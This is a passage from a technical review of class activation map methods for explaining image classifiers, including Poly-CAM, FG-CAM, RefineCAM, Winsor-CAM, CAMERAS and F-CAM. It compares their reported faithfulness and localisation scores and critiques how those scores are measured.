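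| Stage and grid | Relevance-CAM | Score-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (56 × 56) | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Second (28 × 28) | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Third (14 × 14) | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Last (7 × 7) | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

With better weights, the first stage gave nearly the same overlap as the last, although the weights still did not affect which cells of a feature map were bright. No method did better in an early layer than in the last one, so the finer grid did not improve overlap.

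Lee and colleagues also infer that the network's first stage already extracts class-specific features, because Relevance-CAM separated a zebra from an elephant in the same picture at that stage. They reason that if the first stage detected only general edges and textures, no set of weights, one per feature map, could produce a heatmap for one particular class. Zebras are a weak test of this, because a filter for stripes would separate the two animals without detecting anything specific to zebras. In a picture of a magpie on a bar, the heatmaps from the first two stages highlighted both the bar and the bird, while those from the later stages highlighted only the bird.

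### LTGrad-CAM

Dong and colleagues propose LTGrad-CAM, which uses Grad-CAM's gradients but removes the ones most likely to be noise. It drops all negative gradients and, optionally, the smallest positive ones in each feature map. It then averages the remaining gradients into one weight per map and adds up the heatmaps from several stages.

The paper includes LayerCAM with the same choice of stages, and tests both on PASCAL VOC photographs and KSDD2, a set of images of defective industrial surfaces. The figures are for VGG-16 and give the average IoU with hand-drawn outlines.

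| Method | Photographs, last stage | Photographs, all five stages | Defects, last stage | Defects, all five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 25.3% | 21.6% | 25.7% | – |
| LTGrad-CAM, all positive gradients | 26.2% | 26.9% | – | 33.0% |
| LTGrad-CAM, smallest 20% dropped | – | 28.3% | – | 35.4% |
| LayerCAM | 26.1% | 30.8% | 20.5% | 28.9% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that early layers can help single-weight methods too, contrary to the view they attribute to LayerCAM's developers. On photographs, though, the gain was small. With all positive gradients, adding the four earlier stages raised LTGrad-CAM's score by 0.7 points, compared with 4.7 points for LayerCAM.

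LTGrad-CAM with all positive gradients and LayerCAM use the same gradients. The only difference is that LTGrad-CAM averages them within each feature map, so comparing the two is the cleanest available test of using a single weight per map. They were level in the last stage, but with all five stages, LayerCAM led by 4 points on photographs and trailed by 4 points on defects.

The type of picture probably explains the reversal. In a photograph, an edge filter responds to the dog, the fence and the grass, and a single weight highlights all of them. On a plain metal or plastic surface, the filter may respond to little except the defect. A single weight then does less harm, and averaging the gradients to get that weight reduces their noise.

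Noise also affects methods with per-location weights. As Dong and colleagues dropped more of the positive gradients on the defect pictures, scores for Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and a third method rose and then fell. Dropping up to about 40% generally helped.

### Noisy gradients or the single weight

Score-CAM doesn't use gradients, but its heatmaps still got much worse in early layers, with the overlap on ResNet-50 falling from 0.34 to 0.21, so noisy gradients can't be the whole explanation. In the supplement to their paper, Lee and colleagues argue that Score-CAM's weights are poor because it scores each feature map alone, by masking the image with it, without accounting for how the maps work together. Relevance-CAM's better result with the same kind of weight supports their argument, at least on ResNet-50.

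On VGG-16, better single weights helped much less. Lee and colleagues measured Average Drop with only the top half of the pixels visible, on 28 × 28 grids in both networks:

| Network | Grad-CAM, last layer | Grad-CAM, 28 × 28 cells | Relevance-CAM, 28 × 28 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.1% | 74.9% | 39.0% |
| VGG-16 | 23.2% | 85.4% | 72.3% |

Relevance-CAM recovered about 70% of what Grad-CAM lost on ResNet-50 but only about 20% on VGG-16. Lee and colleagues conclude that VGG-16's intermediate layers are not good at extracting class-specific features.

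But in tests by Qiu and colleagues, LayerCAM did well at the same layer of VGG-16, with an Average Drop of 27.3% compared with 72.9% for Grad-CAM. They blurred the hidden pixels, and Lee and colleagues may have hidden them differently, so the two papers' absolute figures aren't comparable. Still, LayerCAM's drop was less than half of Grad-CAM's, while Relevance-CAM's was only a little smaller than Grad-CAM's.

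These results are compatible because the methods use different information. LayerCAM's gradients have passed back through all the later layers, so they carry information from those layers about where the object is. Relevance-CAM takes all its spatial detail from the early feature maps. Its weak result on VGG-16 suggests that few of those maps cover only the object. LayerCAM's strong result shows that the later layers still provide enough information to identify which cells in the early maps matter. Someone studying what an early layer has learned might therefore prefer Relevance-CAM, even where its heatmap explains the class score less well.

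Qiu and colleagues' method, FG-CAM, helps to separate the two faults. It computes Grad-CAM's weighted feature maps in the last layer, then passes their values back cell by cell with the relevance rule. This gives each location its own value without using gradients from early layers. At 56 × 56 cells on VGG-16, insertion minus deletion was 0.064 for Grad-CAM, 0.429 for LayerCAM and 0.494 for FG-CAM. Moving from Grad-CAM to per-location gradients raised the score by 0.365, though part of that may come from dropping negative gradients. Replacing those gradients with relevance added only 0.065, so the single weight per map appears to be the main fault on this network.

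On other networks, per-location weights can localise worse than a single weight per feature map. The supplement to *Relevance-CAM* compares a single relevance-based weight for each map with the relevance of each cell. In an intermediate layer of ResNet-152, with a threshold of 25%, the IoU was 0.42 with the single weight, 0.39 cell by cell, and 0.28 for Grad-CAM. The source of the weights mattered far more here than their number. But whole feature maps are smoother than cell-by-cell relevance and fill a bounding box more completely, which raises the IoU even if some of the highlighted cells had no effect on the class score.

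A stronger reason to prefer per-location weights is that they are more faithful to the model. In the modified VGG-16 with a blind area, an early cell that can't affect the class score has a gradient of exactly zero, so LayerCAM and Zoom-CAM would leave it dark. A single weight for the whole feature map would generally light up that cell if the map is active there, even if the weight came from relevance or cleaned gradients. Using an earlier layer would also shrink the band across the middle of the image that HiResCAM wrongly blacked out in that test, because more of the cells there can affect the score.

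## Combining maps from several layers

The last layer's heatmap usually indicates which region matters for a class, but its cells are too large to show detail. Early layers have small cells, but they respond to edges and textures all over the picture. Several methods therefore use the last layer to pick the region and earlier layers to fill in its shape.

In the earlier example with the dog and the fence, Grad-CAM's heatmap for the early layer was (1.75, 0.75), which lit up the fence although the fence added nothing to the score. In the last layer, the filter does not activate at the fence, so Grad-CAM gives (1.5, 0). Multiplying the two maps cell by cell gives about (2.6, 0), which removes the fence. Keeping the higher value at each location, as Zoom-CAM does, would have left it in.

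### Poly-CAM

*Poly-CAM* starts with the last layer's heatmap and works backwards, in most steps doubling the grid's width and height. Write $C_l$ for an ordinary heatmap of layer $l$, with one weight per feature map, and $U$ for upsampling. Write $\bar C_l$ for a coarse copy of $C_l$ in which one average replaces each block of cells, usually 2 × 2. The combined map $P_l$ is

$$P_L=C_L,\qquad P_l=\frac{C_l}{U(\bar C_l)}\odot U(P_{l+1}),$$

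where $L$ is the last layer and the division is cell by cell.

For example, suppose a cell of the coarse map has a value of 2, and the earlier layer's heatmap has the values 3, 1, 0 and 0 in the same place. Their average is 1, so dividing by it leaves them unchanged, and multiplying by 2 gives 6, 2, 0 and 0, which average 2. This ignores the smoothing that upsampling adds. If the four values were ten times smaller, the division would scale them back up and the result would be the same. The coarse map therefore sets the block's average brightness, and the earlier layer determines only how that brightness is distributed within it.

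When the developers left out the division, the heatmaps shrank to a few high-contrast details such as eyes and beaks, and some highlighted other things, such as a diver next to a shark.

The weights don't use gradients. As in Score-CAM, each feature map becomes a mask $H_k$ over the image, but Poly-CAM can measure the effect of hiding the region as well as showing it:

$$w_k=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(p_c(x)+p_c(x\odot H_k)-p_c\big(x\odot(1-H_k)\big)\Big).$$

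If the class probability is 0.9 for the full picture, 0.6 with only the region visible and 0.2 with the region hidden, the weight is 0.9 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.3. The developers also tested weights based only on showing the region and weights based only on hiding it. The hiding-only weights picked up more of the surroundings, including part of a mountain behind a barn. Their explanation is that context isn't enough to identify an object, but removing it makes the object harder to recognise.

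Because of all these masked images, a heatmap on VGG-16 took about 8.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 for Score-CAM. The 2024 journal version of *Poly-CAM* adds a variant that switches groups of similar feature maps on and off inside the network, which cuts the time to about 1.5 seconds.

The developers measured faithfulness as insertion minus deletion on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. On VGG-16, Poly-CAM and Zoom-CAM scored 0.46, LayerCAM 0.44 and Grad-CAM 0.40. On ResNet-50, Poly-CAM scored 0.39, Zoom-CAM 0.37, and LayerCAM and Grad-CAM both 0.35. RISE, whose maps lack fine detail, scored 0.44 on VGG-16 and 0.39 on ResNet-50. The faster variant matched the full method on ResNet-50 but scored 0.43 on VGG-16.

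The 2022 version also has scores for each step, which show how much the early layers add. The table compares the combined map with an ordinary heatmap from one layer, using the same kind of weights:

| Earliest layer used | VGG-16, combined | VGG-16, that layer alone | ResNet-50, combined | ResNet-50, that layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Fourth stage | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
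| Third stage | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Second stage | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| First stage | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Combining the layers clearly prevents the collapse that occurs in single-weight heatmaps from early layers. The evidence that fine detail improves faithfulness is much weaker. On VGG-16, nearly all the gain came from the first step, from 14 × 14 to 28 × 28 cells, and the next three steps added 0.01. On ResNet-50, an ordinary 14 × 14 heatmap from the fourth stage scored as well as the full 112 × 112 combination.

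Poly-CAM's developers conclude that it locates features more precisely than earlier methods, but their evidence is a set of pictures, and they report no localisation score. In one picture, the heatmap marked the spots on a spotted salamander. In another, it marked some oranges but not the smile drawn on them.

### FG-CAM

Qiu and colleagues do without a separate heatmap for each early layer. Their method, FG-CAM, calculates importance once, in the last layer, and then passes it down through the network's own connections:

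1. Multiply each feature map in the last layer by its weight from Grad-CAM, Score-CAM or a similar method, $I^k_L=\alpha^c_k A^k_L$, but don't add the maps up.
2. Pass these values back one layer at a time with Relevance-CAM's rule for dividing a cell's value among the cells that fed it.
3. At the chosen layer $l$, add up the maps and remove negative values: $L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sum_k I^k_l\big)$.

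In the example with the dog and the fence, the last layer has 1.5 at the dog and 0 at the fence. At the dog, the edge map contributed 3 to the later filter and the fur map contributed 2 × 2 = 4, so they receive 3/7 and 4/7 of the 1.5, or about 0.64 and 0.86. The early heatmap is therefore (1.5, 0), and its total equals the class score, whereas multiplying activations by gradients gave 3.5.

FG-CAM can continue down to the pixels. These can be negative after the usual preparation of the image, so the final step needs a different rule. If a pixel's value $x_i$ must lie between $b_i$ and $h_i$, and $w^+_{ij}$ and $w^-_{ij}$ are the positive and negative parts of its weight, its share is proportional to

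$$x_i w_{ij}-b_i w^+_{ij}-h_i w^-_{ij}.$$

This is never negative. It measures how much more the pixel contributes than it would at its least favourable value.

All the tests used VGG-16 and the same pictures as the comparison of LayerCAM at different depths. In the localisation pictures, one marked object filled at most half the image. These are the results with weights from Grad-CAM:

| Grid | Insertion minus deletion | Insertion minus deletion, with denoising | Energy share in the box | Energy share, with denoising |
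|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 14 | 0.506 | 0.491 | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| 28 × 28 | 0.498 | 0.489 | 51.0% | 65.7% |
| 56 × 56 | 0.494 | 0.486 | 50.9% | 65.5% |
| 224 × 224 | 0.521 | 0.501 | 49.5% | 65.5% |

FG-CAM's faithfulness score barely changed between the 14 × 14 and 56 × 56 grids, while LayerCAM's changed more. Qiu and colleagues treat this stability as FG-CAM's main strength, but it also means that 16 times as many cells brought no measurable improvement in faithfulness or localisation. The 224 × 224 grid scored slightly better on faithfulness, but its test also ranked pixels with negative values, which the other tests left out. The comparison also lacks a score for Grad-CAM's ordinary 7 × 7 heatmap, so it can't show whether the fine map is more faithful than the coarse one it came from.

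Denoising, an extra step between steps 1 and 2, subtracts the average from each weighted feature map, then keeps only the strongest patterns the maps share (the top 10% of singular values). It raised the energy share by about 15 points and slightly lowered the faithfulness score. This may be because, as Qiu and colleagues describe the step, they never add the averages back, so areas of below-average importance tend to become negative and the final ReLU removes them. That concentrates the heatmap without adding information about where the object is.

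At the pixel level, the two kinds of score ranked methods differently. Plain relevance propagation from the class score, without a CAM heatmap, scored 0.454 for faithfulness and had 48.4% of its brightness in the box. CLRP, which also subtracts the relevance of other classes, had 59.5% in the box but scored only 0.376 for faithfulness. Qiu and colleagues found that CLRP often deleted important parts of the object.

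### RefineCAM

RefineCAM is the simplest of these methods. Domeniconi and colleagues, who proposed it in May 2026, take any CAM method, compute a heatmap at the end of several stages, enlarge them all to the size of the image and multiply them:

$$L^c_{l,\text{Refine}}=\prod_{l'\ge l}U\big(L^c_{l'}\big).$$

The product includes the chosen layer $l$ and every deeper layer on the list. A final step rescales the result to between 0 and 1. A pixel stays bright only if it is bright in every layer, so the product works like a soft logical "and".

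The researchers applied it to five methods at the shallowest stage of four networks, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The table gives the ARCC score before and after:

| Method | VGG11 | ResNet18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.37 → 0.51 | 0.15 → 0.07 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.30 → 0.27 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| Score-CAM | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.41 → 0.50 | 0.34 → 0.35 |
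| ShapleyCAM | 0.44 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.57 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.42 → 0.48 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.28 → 0.19 | 0.39 → 0.36 |

The score rose in 13 of the 20 cases. On three of the networks, a refined heatmap had the highest score of any method in the study. On VGG11, DeepLIFT, which doesn't use CAM heatmaps, scored highest at 0.54.

Four of the seven losses were on Swin-Tiny, a transformer, probably because its deep heatmaps are poor. Multiplying by a poor map can only make the result worse. In Cai's tests, HiResCAM did worse than random weights on a late layer of a transformer of this type. Score-CAM, the only one of the five methods that uses no gradients, was also the only one whose results improved on Swin-Tiny.

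Guided Grad-CAM got worse on all four networks. Its heatmaps already contain pixel-level detail, often as scattered dots, and multiplying several of them probably leaves too few dots to explain much.

The gains are hard to interpret because Domeniconi and colleagues also designed ARCC, the only measure they report for RefineCAM, and multiplication tends to raise ARCC simply by making heatmaps darker. They also tested combining layers with the geometric mean, which is the $N$th root of the product of $N$ maps. Taking a root keeps all the pixels in the same order, so the ROAD part of ARCC can't change. Yet the product scored 0.63 and the geometric mean 0.57 for Grad-CAM++, and 0.70 and 0.64 for Score-CAM. The difference must come from the parts of ARCC that depend on brightness, rather than from better noise filtering, as Domeniconi and colleagues suggest.

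That comparison also used the four networks, with 100 pictures, and LayerCAM with RefineCAM averaged 0.74. Its best score on any network in the main experiment was 0.64. The two experiments probably differed in more than the choice of pictures, which is another reason not to read much into small gains.

ROAD scores before and after refinement would show whether the ranking of pixels had improved. None of the results measures localisation.

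### Weighted sums of layers

Other methods add the layers' heatmaps up instead of multiplying them, which raises the question of how much each layer should count. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Winsor-CAM*, compute a Grad-CAM heatmap for every convolutional layer and give each layer a score, the average of its Grad-CAM weights:

$$\Gamma_l=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{1}{K_l}\sum_k\alpha^c_{l,k}\Big),$$

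where $K_l$ is the number of feature maps. Layers with a score of zero drop out. The method then caps the highest scores at a percentile $p$ that the user picks, a technique called Winsorization, and rescales them to lie between 0.1 and 1. These numbers weight the heatmaps in the sum. A low $p$ makes the layers count almost equally, while a high $p$ lets those with the highest scores dominate.

The researchers tested six networks on PASCAL VOC photographs that contained objects of only one class. Their headline result is for DenseNet-121, where the average IoU with the object outlines rose from 0.390 with Grad-CAM to 0.468. But that figure uses the best $p$ for each image, which they found by comparing the heatmaps with the correct outline. Someone explaining a new image has no outline to compare with. The other results for the same network show where the gain came from:

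| Heatmap | IoU |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 0.390 |
| Plain average of all layers | 0.428 |
| Winsor-CAM, same $p$ for every image | 0.441 to 0.445 |
| Winsor-CAM, final block of layers, best $p$ per image | 0.450 |
| Winsor-CAM, all layers, best $p$ per image | 0.468 |

The IoU was 0.442 with $p=0$, which gives every remaining layer the same weight, and 0.443 with $p=100$, which removes the cap. The capping that gives the method its name therefore made almost no difference on average.

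A finer grid doesn't explain most of the gain either. With the best $p$ for each image, the final block alone accounts for 0.060 of the 0.078 improvement, and all its layers normally have 7 × 7 cells. Part of the gain may come from a weak baseline. DenseNet-121's last convolution produces only 32 of the 1,024 feature maps that go into the pooling, so if Grad-CAM used only that layer's output, it left out the other 992.

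Wall and colleagues report smaller gains in faithfulness. With a fixed $p$, insertion was between 0.636 and 0.643, compared with 0.623 for Grad-CAM, and deletion was between 0.208 and 0.215, compared with 0.242. On EfficientNet-B0, the method had a lower IoU than Grad-CAM even with the best $p$ for each image. It scored 0.391 on photographs, compared with 0.398 for Grad-CAM, and 0.241 on endoscopy images of polyps, compared with 0.342.

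In *Integrative CAM* (2024), Singh, Chaudhuri and colleagues make altered copies of the image by adding noise and hiding random pixels, then score each layer by its activations and gradients across these copies. They keep the highest-scoring layers that together make up 95% of the total score.

*Spatial Attention-based Multi-layer Fusion Method For High-Quality Class Activation Maps* (Zhang, Zhang and Shao, 2024) introduces SAMLCAM. It combines the usual weights for feature maps with spatial attention, meaning weights that favour locations likely to contain the object, and then merges several layers. In tests on ImageNet with five networks, it beat the weakest of five rival methods by more than 7% on localisation with boxes and by more than 9.85% on the energy share. These figures don't show how it compares with the strongest rival. The researchers acknowledge that SAMLCAM loses some faithfulness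 because its tighter heatmaps cut away context around the object, which lowers the classifier's confidence. They put the gap to other methods at no more than 2%.

### What multiplication cannot restore

When heatmaps from several layers are multiplied, the result is zero wherever any one of them is zero. If the deep heatmap misses a small second animal in the picture, detail from an early layer cannot restore it. Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge this limit for RefineCAM, and it also applies to Poly-CAM.

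For example, in the VGG-16 with a blind area, HiResCAM's last-layer heatmap wrongly blacked out a band across the middle of the image. An earlier layer could show some of that band's influence on the score, but if RefineCAM included the last layer's heatmap in its product, most of the band would stay black.

FG-CAM is less restricted. It passes a cell's importance to everything that fed the cell, so some can spread from the upper cells into the band below. It still depends on its starting weights, because importance missing from the last layer can't reappear in earlier layers. A weighted sum such as Winsor-CAM doesn't have this limit, so it can restore a missed region, but it can also restore the fence.

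### Borrowed edges

A heatmap from a deep layer can remove edges outside the region it highlights, but it can't separate the edges inside that region that the network used from those it didn't. Early layers respond strongly to outlines, so a combined heatmap may trace an object closely even if its outline had no effect on the class score.

Suppose a bird covers two cells of the last layer, one over its head and one over its back, and each contributes 4 to the class score. In an early layer, each of these cells splits into two, one on the bird's outline and one inside it. An edge filter has a value of 2 on the outline of the head and 6 on the outline of the back, which stands out against the sky. A feather filter has a value of 2 inside the back. The network uses the edge at the head, because it shows the beak, and the feathers on the back. The gradient is therefore 2 for the edge filter on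 the head's outline, 2 for the feather filter inside the back, and 0 everywhere else. Averaging over the four cells gives both filters a weight of 0.5.

| Map | Head, outline | Head, inside | Back, outline | Back, inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True contribution | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Last layer, enlarged | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Early layer, single weights | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Product of the two, as in RefineCAM | 4 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
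| Poly-CAM's formula with these weights | 8 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

The brightest cell in RefineCAM's heatmap is the outline of the back, which had no effect on the score. Poly-CAM's formula gives the head and the back the same total brightness but puts three quarters of the back's brightness on its outline. Both combined heatmaps show the back in finer detail than the coarse one, but they are brightest in the wrong place.

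Per-location weights avoid this error. With LayerCAM, the early heatmap would be 4, 0, 0 and 4, and multiplying it by the last layer's heatmap would keep those proportions. RefineCAM is therefore better justified with LayerCAM than with Grad-CAM++, although its gains for LayerCAM were small.

FG-CAM follows the network's connections, so it would assign no importance to an edge that fed no important cell. But its rule ignores negative contributions. Suppose one edge filter adds 3 to a later cell, another edge filter at the same place subtracts 3, and a feather filter adds 1. The later cell's value is 1 with or without the two edge filters, but FG-CAM would still assign three quarters of the cell's importance to the edge.

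An example from *Poly-CAM* shows why this matters to users. A VGG-16 network trained to find defects in stone tiles wrongly classified an undamaged tile as broken. Poly-CAM's heatmap traced the dark veins in the stone, and the paper concludes that the network mistook them for cracks. That may be right, but if the veins were also the strongest edges in the picture, a coarse heatmap from a deep layer combined with edges from shallower layers would have traced them too.

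### Tests that could detect borrowed edges

Localisation scores can't detect the problem. People mark objects by their outlines, so a borrowed outline improves the match.

Insertion and deletion are only slightly better, especially in the versions these papers used. Both *Poly-CAM* and Qiu and colleagues replaced missing pixels with a blurred copy of the picture. Blurring changes smooth areas very little, so insertion mostly restores edges and texture. A heatmap that ranks all the edges in the right region first will do well, whether or not the network used each one. Only a heatmap that ranked the useful edges above the useless ones would score higher.

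A useful control would be to multiply the last layer's heatmap by the output of an ordinary edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and doesn't use the classifier. If the result scored as well as Poly-CAM or RefineCAM, their fine detail would contain no measurable information about the network. The papers that introduced Poly-CAM, FG-CAM and RefineCAM don't include this comparison.

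The randomisation check doesn't settle the question either. Poly-CAM's developers applied it to VGG-16 and judged the results by eye. The heatmaps quickly stopped distinguishing between classes once the last layers had random parameters, and details disappeared gradually as the randomisation moved towards the first layer. The method passes because its heatmaps depend on what the network learned. But an edge from an early filter would also survive until the randomisation reached that filter, even if the later layers had never used it.

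The *Where's Waldo?* pictures would be a much better test. A coarse cell that contains a small triangle also contains parts of the crowded scene around it. A method that borrows edges would highlight lines from that scene too, which would count as errors. The test would still miss a borrowed edge that belonged to the triangle itself. Domeniconi and colleagues report no results for RefineCAM on these pictures.

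These methods could do worst on the VGG-16 with a blind area, where Grad-CAM's heatmap had a faint patch over an animal in that area. FG-CAM would start from that patch and pass its brightness down to the pixels, and Poly-CAM would add detail from the early layers to any patch in its own map. Either method could then produce a recognisable drawing of an animal that had no effect on the score. None of the three methods was among the eight that Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested.

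## Tensor decomposition, larger inputs and trained upsampling

Using earlier layers is one way to get a finer grid. Another is to enlarge the input image, so that the classifier's last layer produces more cells, and a third is to train a second network to turn a coarse heatmap into a full-size one. A further method keeps the coarse grid and uses tensor decomposition to search for better weights.

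### Tucker saliency maps

EigenCAM, which needs no class score, looks for the combination of feature maps that varies most, after flattening each 7 × 7 grid into a list of 49 numbers. Bouayed, Deslauriers-Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *CNN Explainability with Multivector Tucker Saliency Maps for Self-Supervised Models*, argue that flattening disrupts the spatial relationships between cells and makes the weights less accurate. They keep the layer's output as a three-dimensional block and apply Tucker decomposition, which describes the block by separate patterns for feature maps, rows and columns:

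$$A^k_{ij}=\sum_{p,q,r}G_{pqr}\,U_{kp}\,V_{iq}\,T_{jr}.$$

Each column of $U$ is a combination of feature maps, each column of $V$ is a pattern across the grid's rows, and each column of $T$ is a pattern across its columns. The core $G$ records how strongly the patterns occur together. The strongest combination of feature maps comes first, and the heatmap uses it as weights:

$$L_{ij}=\Big|\sum_k U_{k1}A^k_{ij}\Big|.$$

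The weight $U_{k1}$ doesn't depend on $i$ or $j$, so a Tucker saliency map has a single weight per feature map, as Grad-CAM does. On ResNet-50 the map still has 49 cells.

It is also doubtful that the decomposition itself improves the weights. The strongest combination depends only on how similar the feature maps are to each other, which you can calculate by multiplying two maps cell by cell and adding up the products. Flattening both maps leaves that sum unchanged. The code printed with the paper keeps every pattern instead of only the strongest few, and in that case the block and the flattened lists have the same strongest combination. (The code also appears to select a row of $U$ where the formula calls for a column, so the tested weights may have been something else.)

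Two other changes could explain the better results. The printed code for a flattened version first subtracts each feature map's average, but the Tucker code doesn't. The Tucker heatmap also takes absolute values, while EigenCAM sets negative values to zero. The sign of the strongest combination is arbitrary, so an object can have strongly negative values and disappear from an EigenCAM heatmap.

Bouayed and colleagues put the gain over EigenCAM at about 50%. For ordinary classifiers, they measured Average Drop on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images:

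| Network | EigenCAM | Tucker map | Reduction | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 38.5% | 16.9% | 56% | 13.0% |
| VGG-16 | 47.3% | 26.7% | 43% | 17.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 36.2% | 30.9% | 15% | 32.5% |

The paper reports a 57% improvement for VGG-16, but 57% is the share of EigenCAM's drop that remained, so the drop fell by 43%. The share of images whose masked version got a higher probability rose from 21.4% to 37.3% on ResNet-50 and fell slightly on ConvNeXt.

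Part of the gain probably reflects broader heatmaps, which Average Drop favours. Bouayed and colleagues note that their maps highlight more of each picture. They also tested a flattened version that sums the absolute values for every combination, weighted by strength. On VGG-16 its Average Drop was 25.6%, slightly better than the Tucker map's, so a large gain is possible without the three-dimensional block.

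The method is more useful for self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled images and have no class score to explain. On five of these, Average Drop fell by 45% to 57%. But a separate, ordinary classifier judged the masked images, so this test mostly shows whether the highlighted region contains a recognisable object. A more relevant test compared the network's own output for the original and masked images. The difference was 32% to 73% smaller with Tucker maps than with EigenCAM. Overlap with object outlines also improved, for example from 26.4% to 40.0% on the SwAV network.

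Like EigenCAM, the method ignores classes. In one picture of a gymnast, the Tucker map highlighted the gymnast, the balance beam and the spectators.

As average pooling predicts, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM all had the same Average Drop on ResNet-50, 13.01%, while on VGG-16 their scores differed.

### CAMERAS

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *CAMERAS*, enlarge the grid by enlarging the image. Given a picture 1,000 pixels wide, ResNet-50's last layer has about 31 cells across instead of 7, and each cell covers about 7 pixels of the original picture instead of 32. The method works as follows:

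1. Enlarge the image in seven steps, up to about 1,000 pixels wide.
2. At each size, run the network forward and backward, and keep the last layer's feature maps and gradients. Skip any size at which the predicted class changes.
3. Resize all the feature maps and gradients to the size of the original image, and average each over the sizes.
4. Multiply the averaged feature maps by the averaged gradients, cell by cell, and add up the products.

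With bars for the averages, the heatmap is

$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \bar g^k\odot\bar A^k\Big).$$

Jalwana and colleagues criticise Grad-CAM for its coarse grid and for reducing the gradients to a single number per feature map. They consider the gradients at individual cells too noisy to use directly, so they average them over several input sizes.

On a standard ResNet, only the larger grid can make a difference. Average pooling gives every cell of a feature map the same gradient at any image size, so $\bar g^k$ is also constant across the map. With a linear layer after the pooling, it is proportional to the class weight $w^c_k$, and the formula reduces to

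$$L^c\propto\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w^c_k\,\bar A^k\Big).$$

This is the average of the ordinary CAM heatmaps for all the image sizes. The average includes the coarse 7 × 7 heatmap, so some of its blur remains.

Larger inputs also reduce the spill between distant parts of the picture. The receptive field of a cell in ResNet-50's last layer is still 483 pixels wide, but that is less than half the width of the largest copy.

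In the pointing game, the gain was clear on ResNet-50 but not on VGG-16. The figures are for PASCAL VOC 2007 and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes:

| Pictures | ResNet-50: Grad-CAM | ResNet-50: CAMERAS | VGG-16: Grad-CAM | VGG-16: CAMERAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 90.4% | 94.2% | 86.6% | 86.2% |
| COCO | 57.3% | 69.9% | 54.2% | 55.4% |

Jalwana and colleagues attribute the difference to ResNet-50 being the better classifier. The gain on COCO means the heatmap's peak landed on the right object more often.

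CAMERAS also proposes a measure that divides the class probability for the masked image by the heatmap's average brightness. On ResNet, CAMERAS scored 3.20 and Grad-CAM scored 2.33. The measure directly rewards compact heatmaps, because darkening a heatmap raises its score as long as the network still recognises the picture.

A more informative example is a photograph that an Inception network labels "chocolate sauce". Earlier studies altered the image and found that the network associated the label with the spoon rather than the sauce in the cup. CAMERAS highlighted the spoon too, without tuning for that picture. It also passed the randomisation check, because its heatmap changed as soon as the final layer's parameters were randomised.

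The main objection to CAMERAS is that it explains the network's response to enlarged copies of the image as well as to the original. Enlarging an image adds no information, but it may activate different filters, for example when feathers appear at four times their usual size. Skipping the sizes that change the predicted class only partly prevents this, because the network can use different evidence to predict the same class.

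### F-CAM

*F-CAM* (Belharbi, Sarraf and colleagues, 2022) trains a second network, a decoder, to produce the full-size heatmap. The decoder takes feature maps from several layers of the classifier and gradually enlarges them. For every pixel, it produces a foreground value and a background value that add up to 1.

The classifier stays frozen while the decoder learns. There are no object outlines to learn from, so three other sources of guidance replace them:

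- **The coarse heatmap.** An automatic threshold picks out its bright pixels as probable foreground, and its darkest pixels count as background. Each training step uses only one random pixel from each group, so that the decoder doesn't simply copy the blob.
- **Colour and distance.** The decoder incurs a penalty if it separates nearby pixels of similar colour.
- **Size.** A further term pushes both the foreground and the background to be large, because coarse heatmaps often cover only part of an object.

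Apart from the size term, the decoder minimises

$$\alpha\sum_{p\in\Omega'}H(Y_p,S_p)+\lambda R(S,X).$$

Here $\Omega'$ is the set of sampled pixels, $Y_p$ is a pixel's label from the coarse heatmap and $S_p$ is the decoder's output. $H$ measures the disagreement between $Y_p$ and $S_p$, $R$ is the colour penalty for image $X$, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are weights that balance the terms.

The boxes improved greatly. The table gives results for ResNet-50 on the CUB birds, where a box counts as correct if its IoU with the marked box is above 0.5, even if the network names the wrong species. The last two columns give a pixel-by-pixel score for matching object outlines in OpenImages, a more varied dataset.

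| Coarse heatmap | Birds, coarse | Birds, F-CAM | OpenImages, coarse | OpenImages, F-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 71.5% | 90.3% | 56.8% | 72.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 73.1% | 90.5% | 60.1% | 70.9% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 81.9% | 91.0% | 60.2% | 66.3% |
| LayerCAM | 85.2% | 92.4% | 61.1% | 65.3% |

All of this evidence concerns localisation, and there is good reason to doubt that the heatmaps are equally faithful to the classifier. If a classifier recognised a bird by its beak, the coarse heatmap would be brightest at the head, but the colour and size terms tend to make the decoder fill in the body. The resulting heatmap would cover the bird more accurately but would be a worse explanation of the classification, because it would highlight parts the classifier did not rely on.

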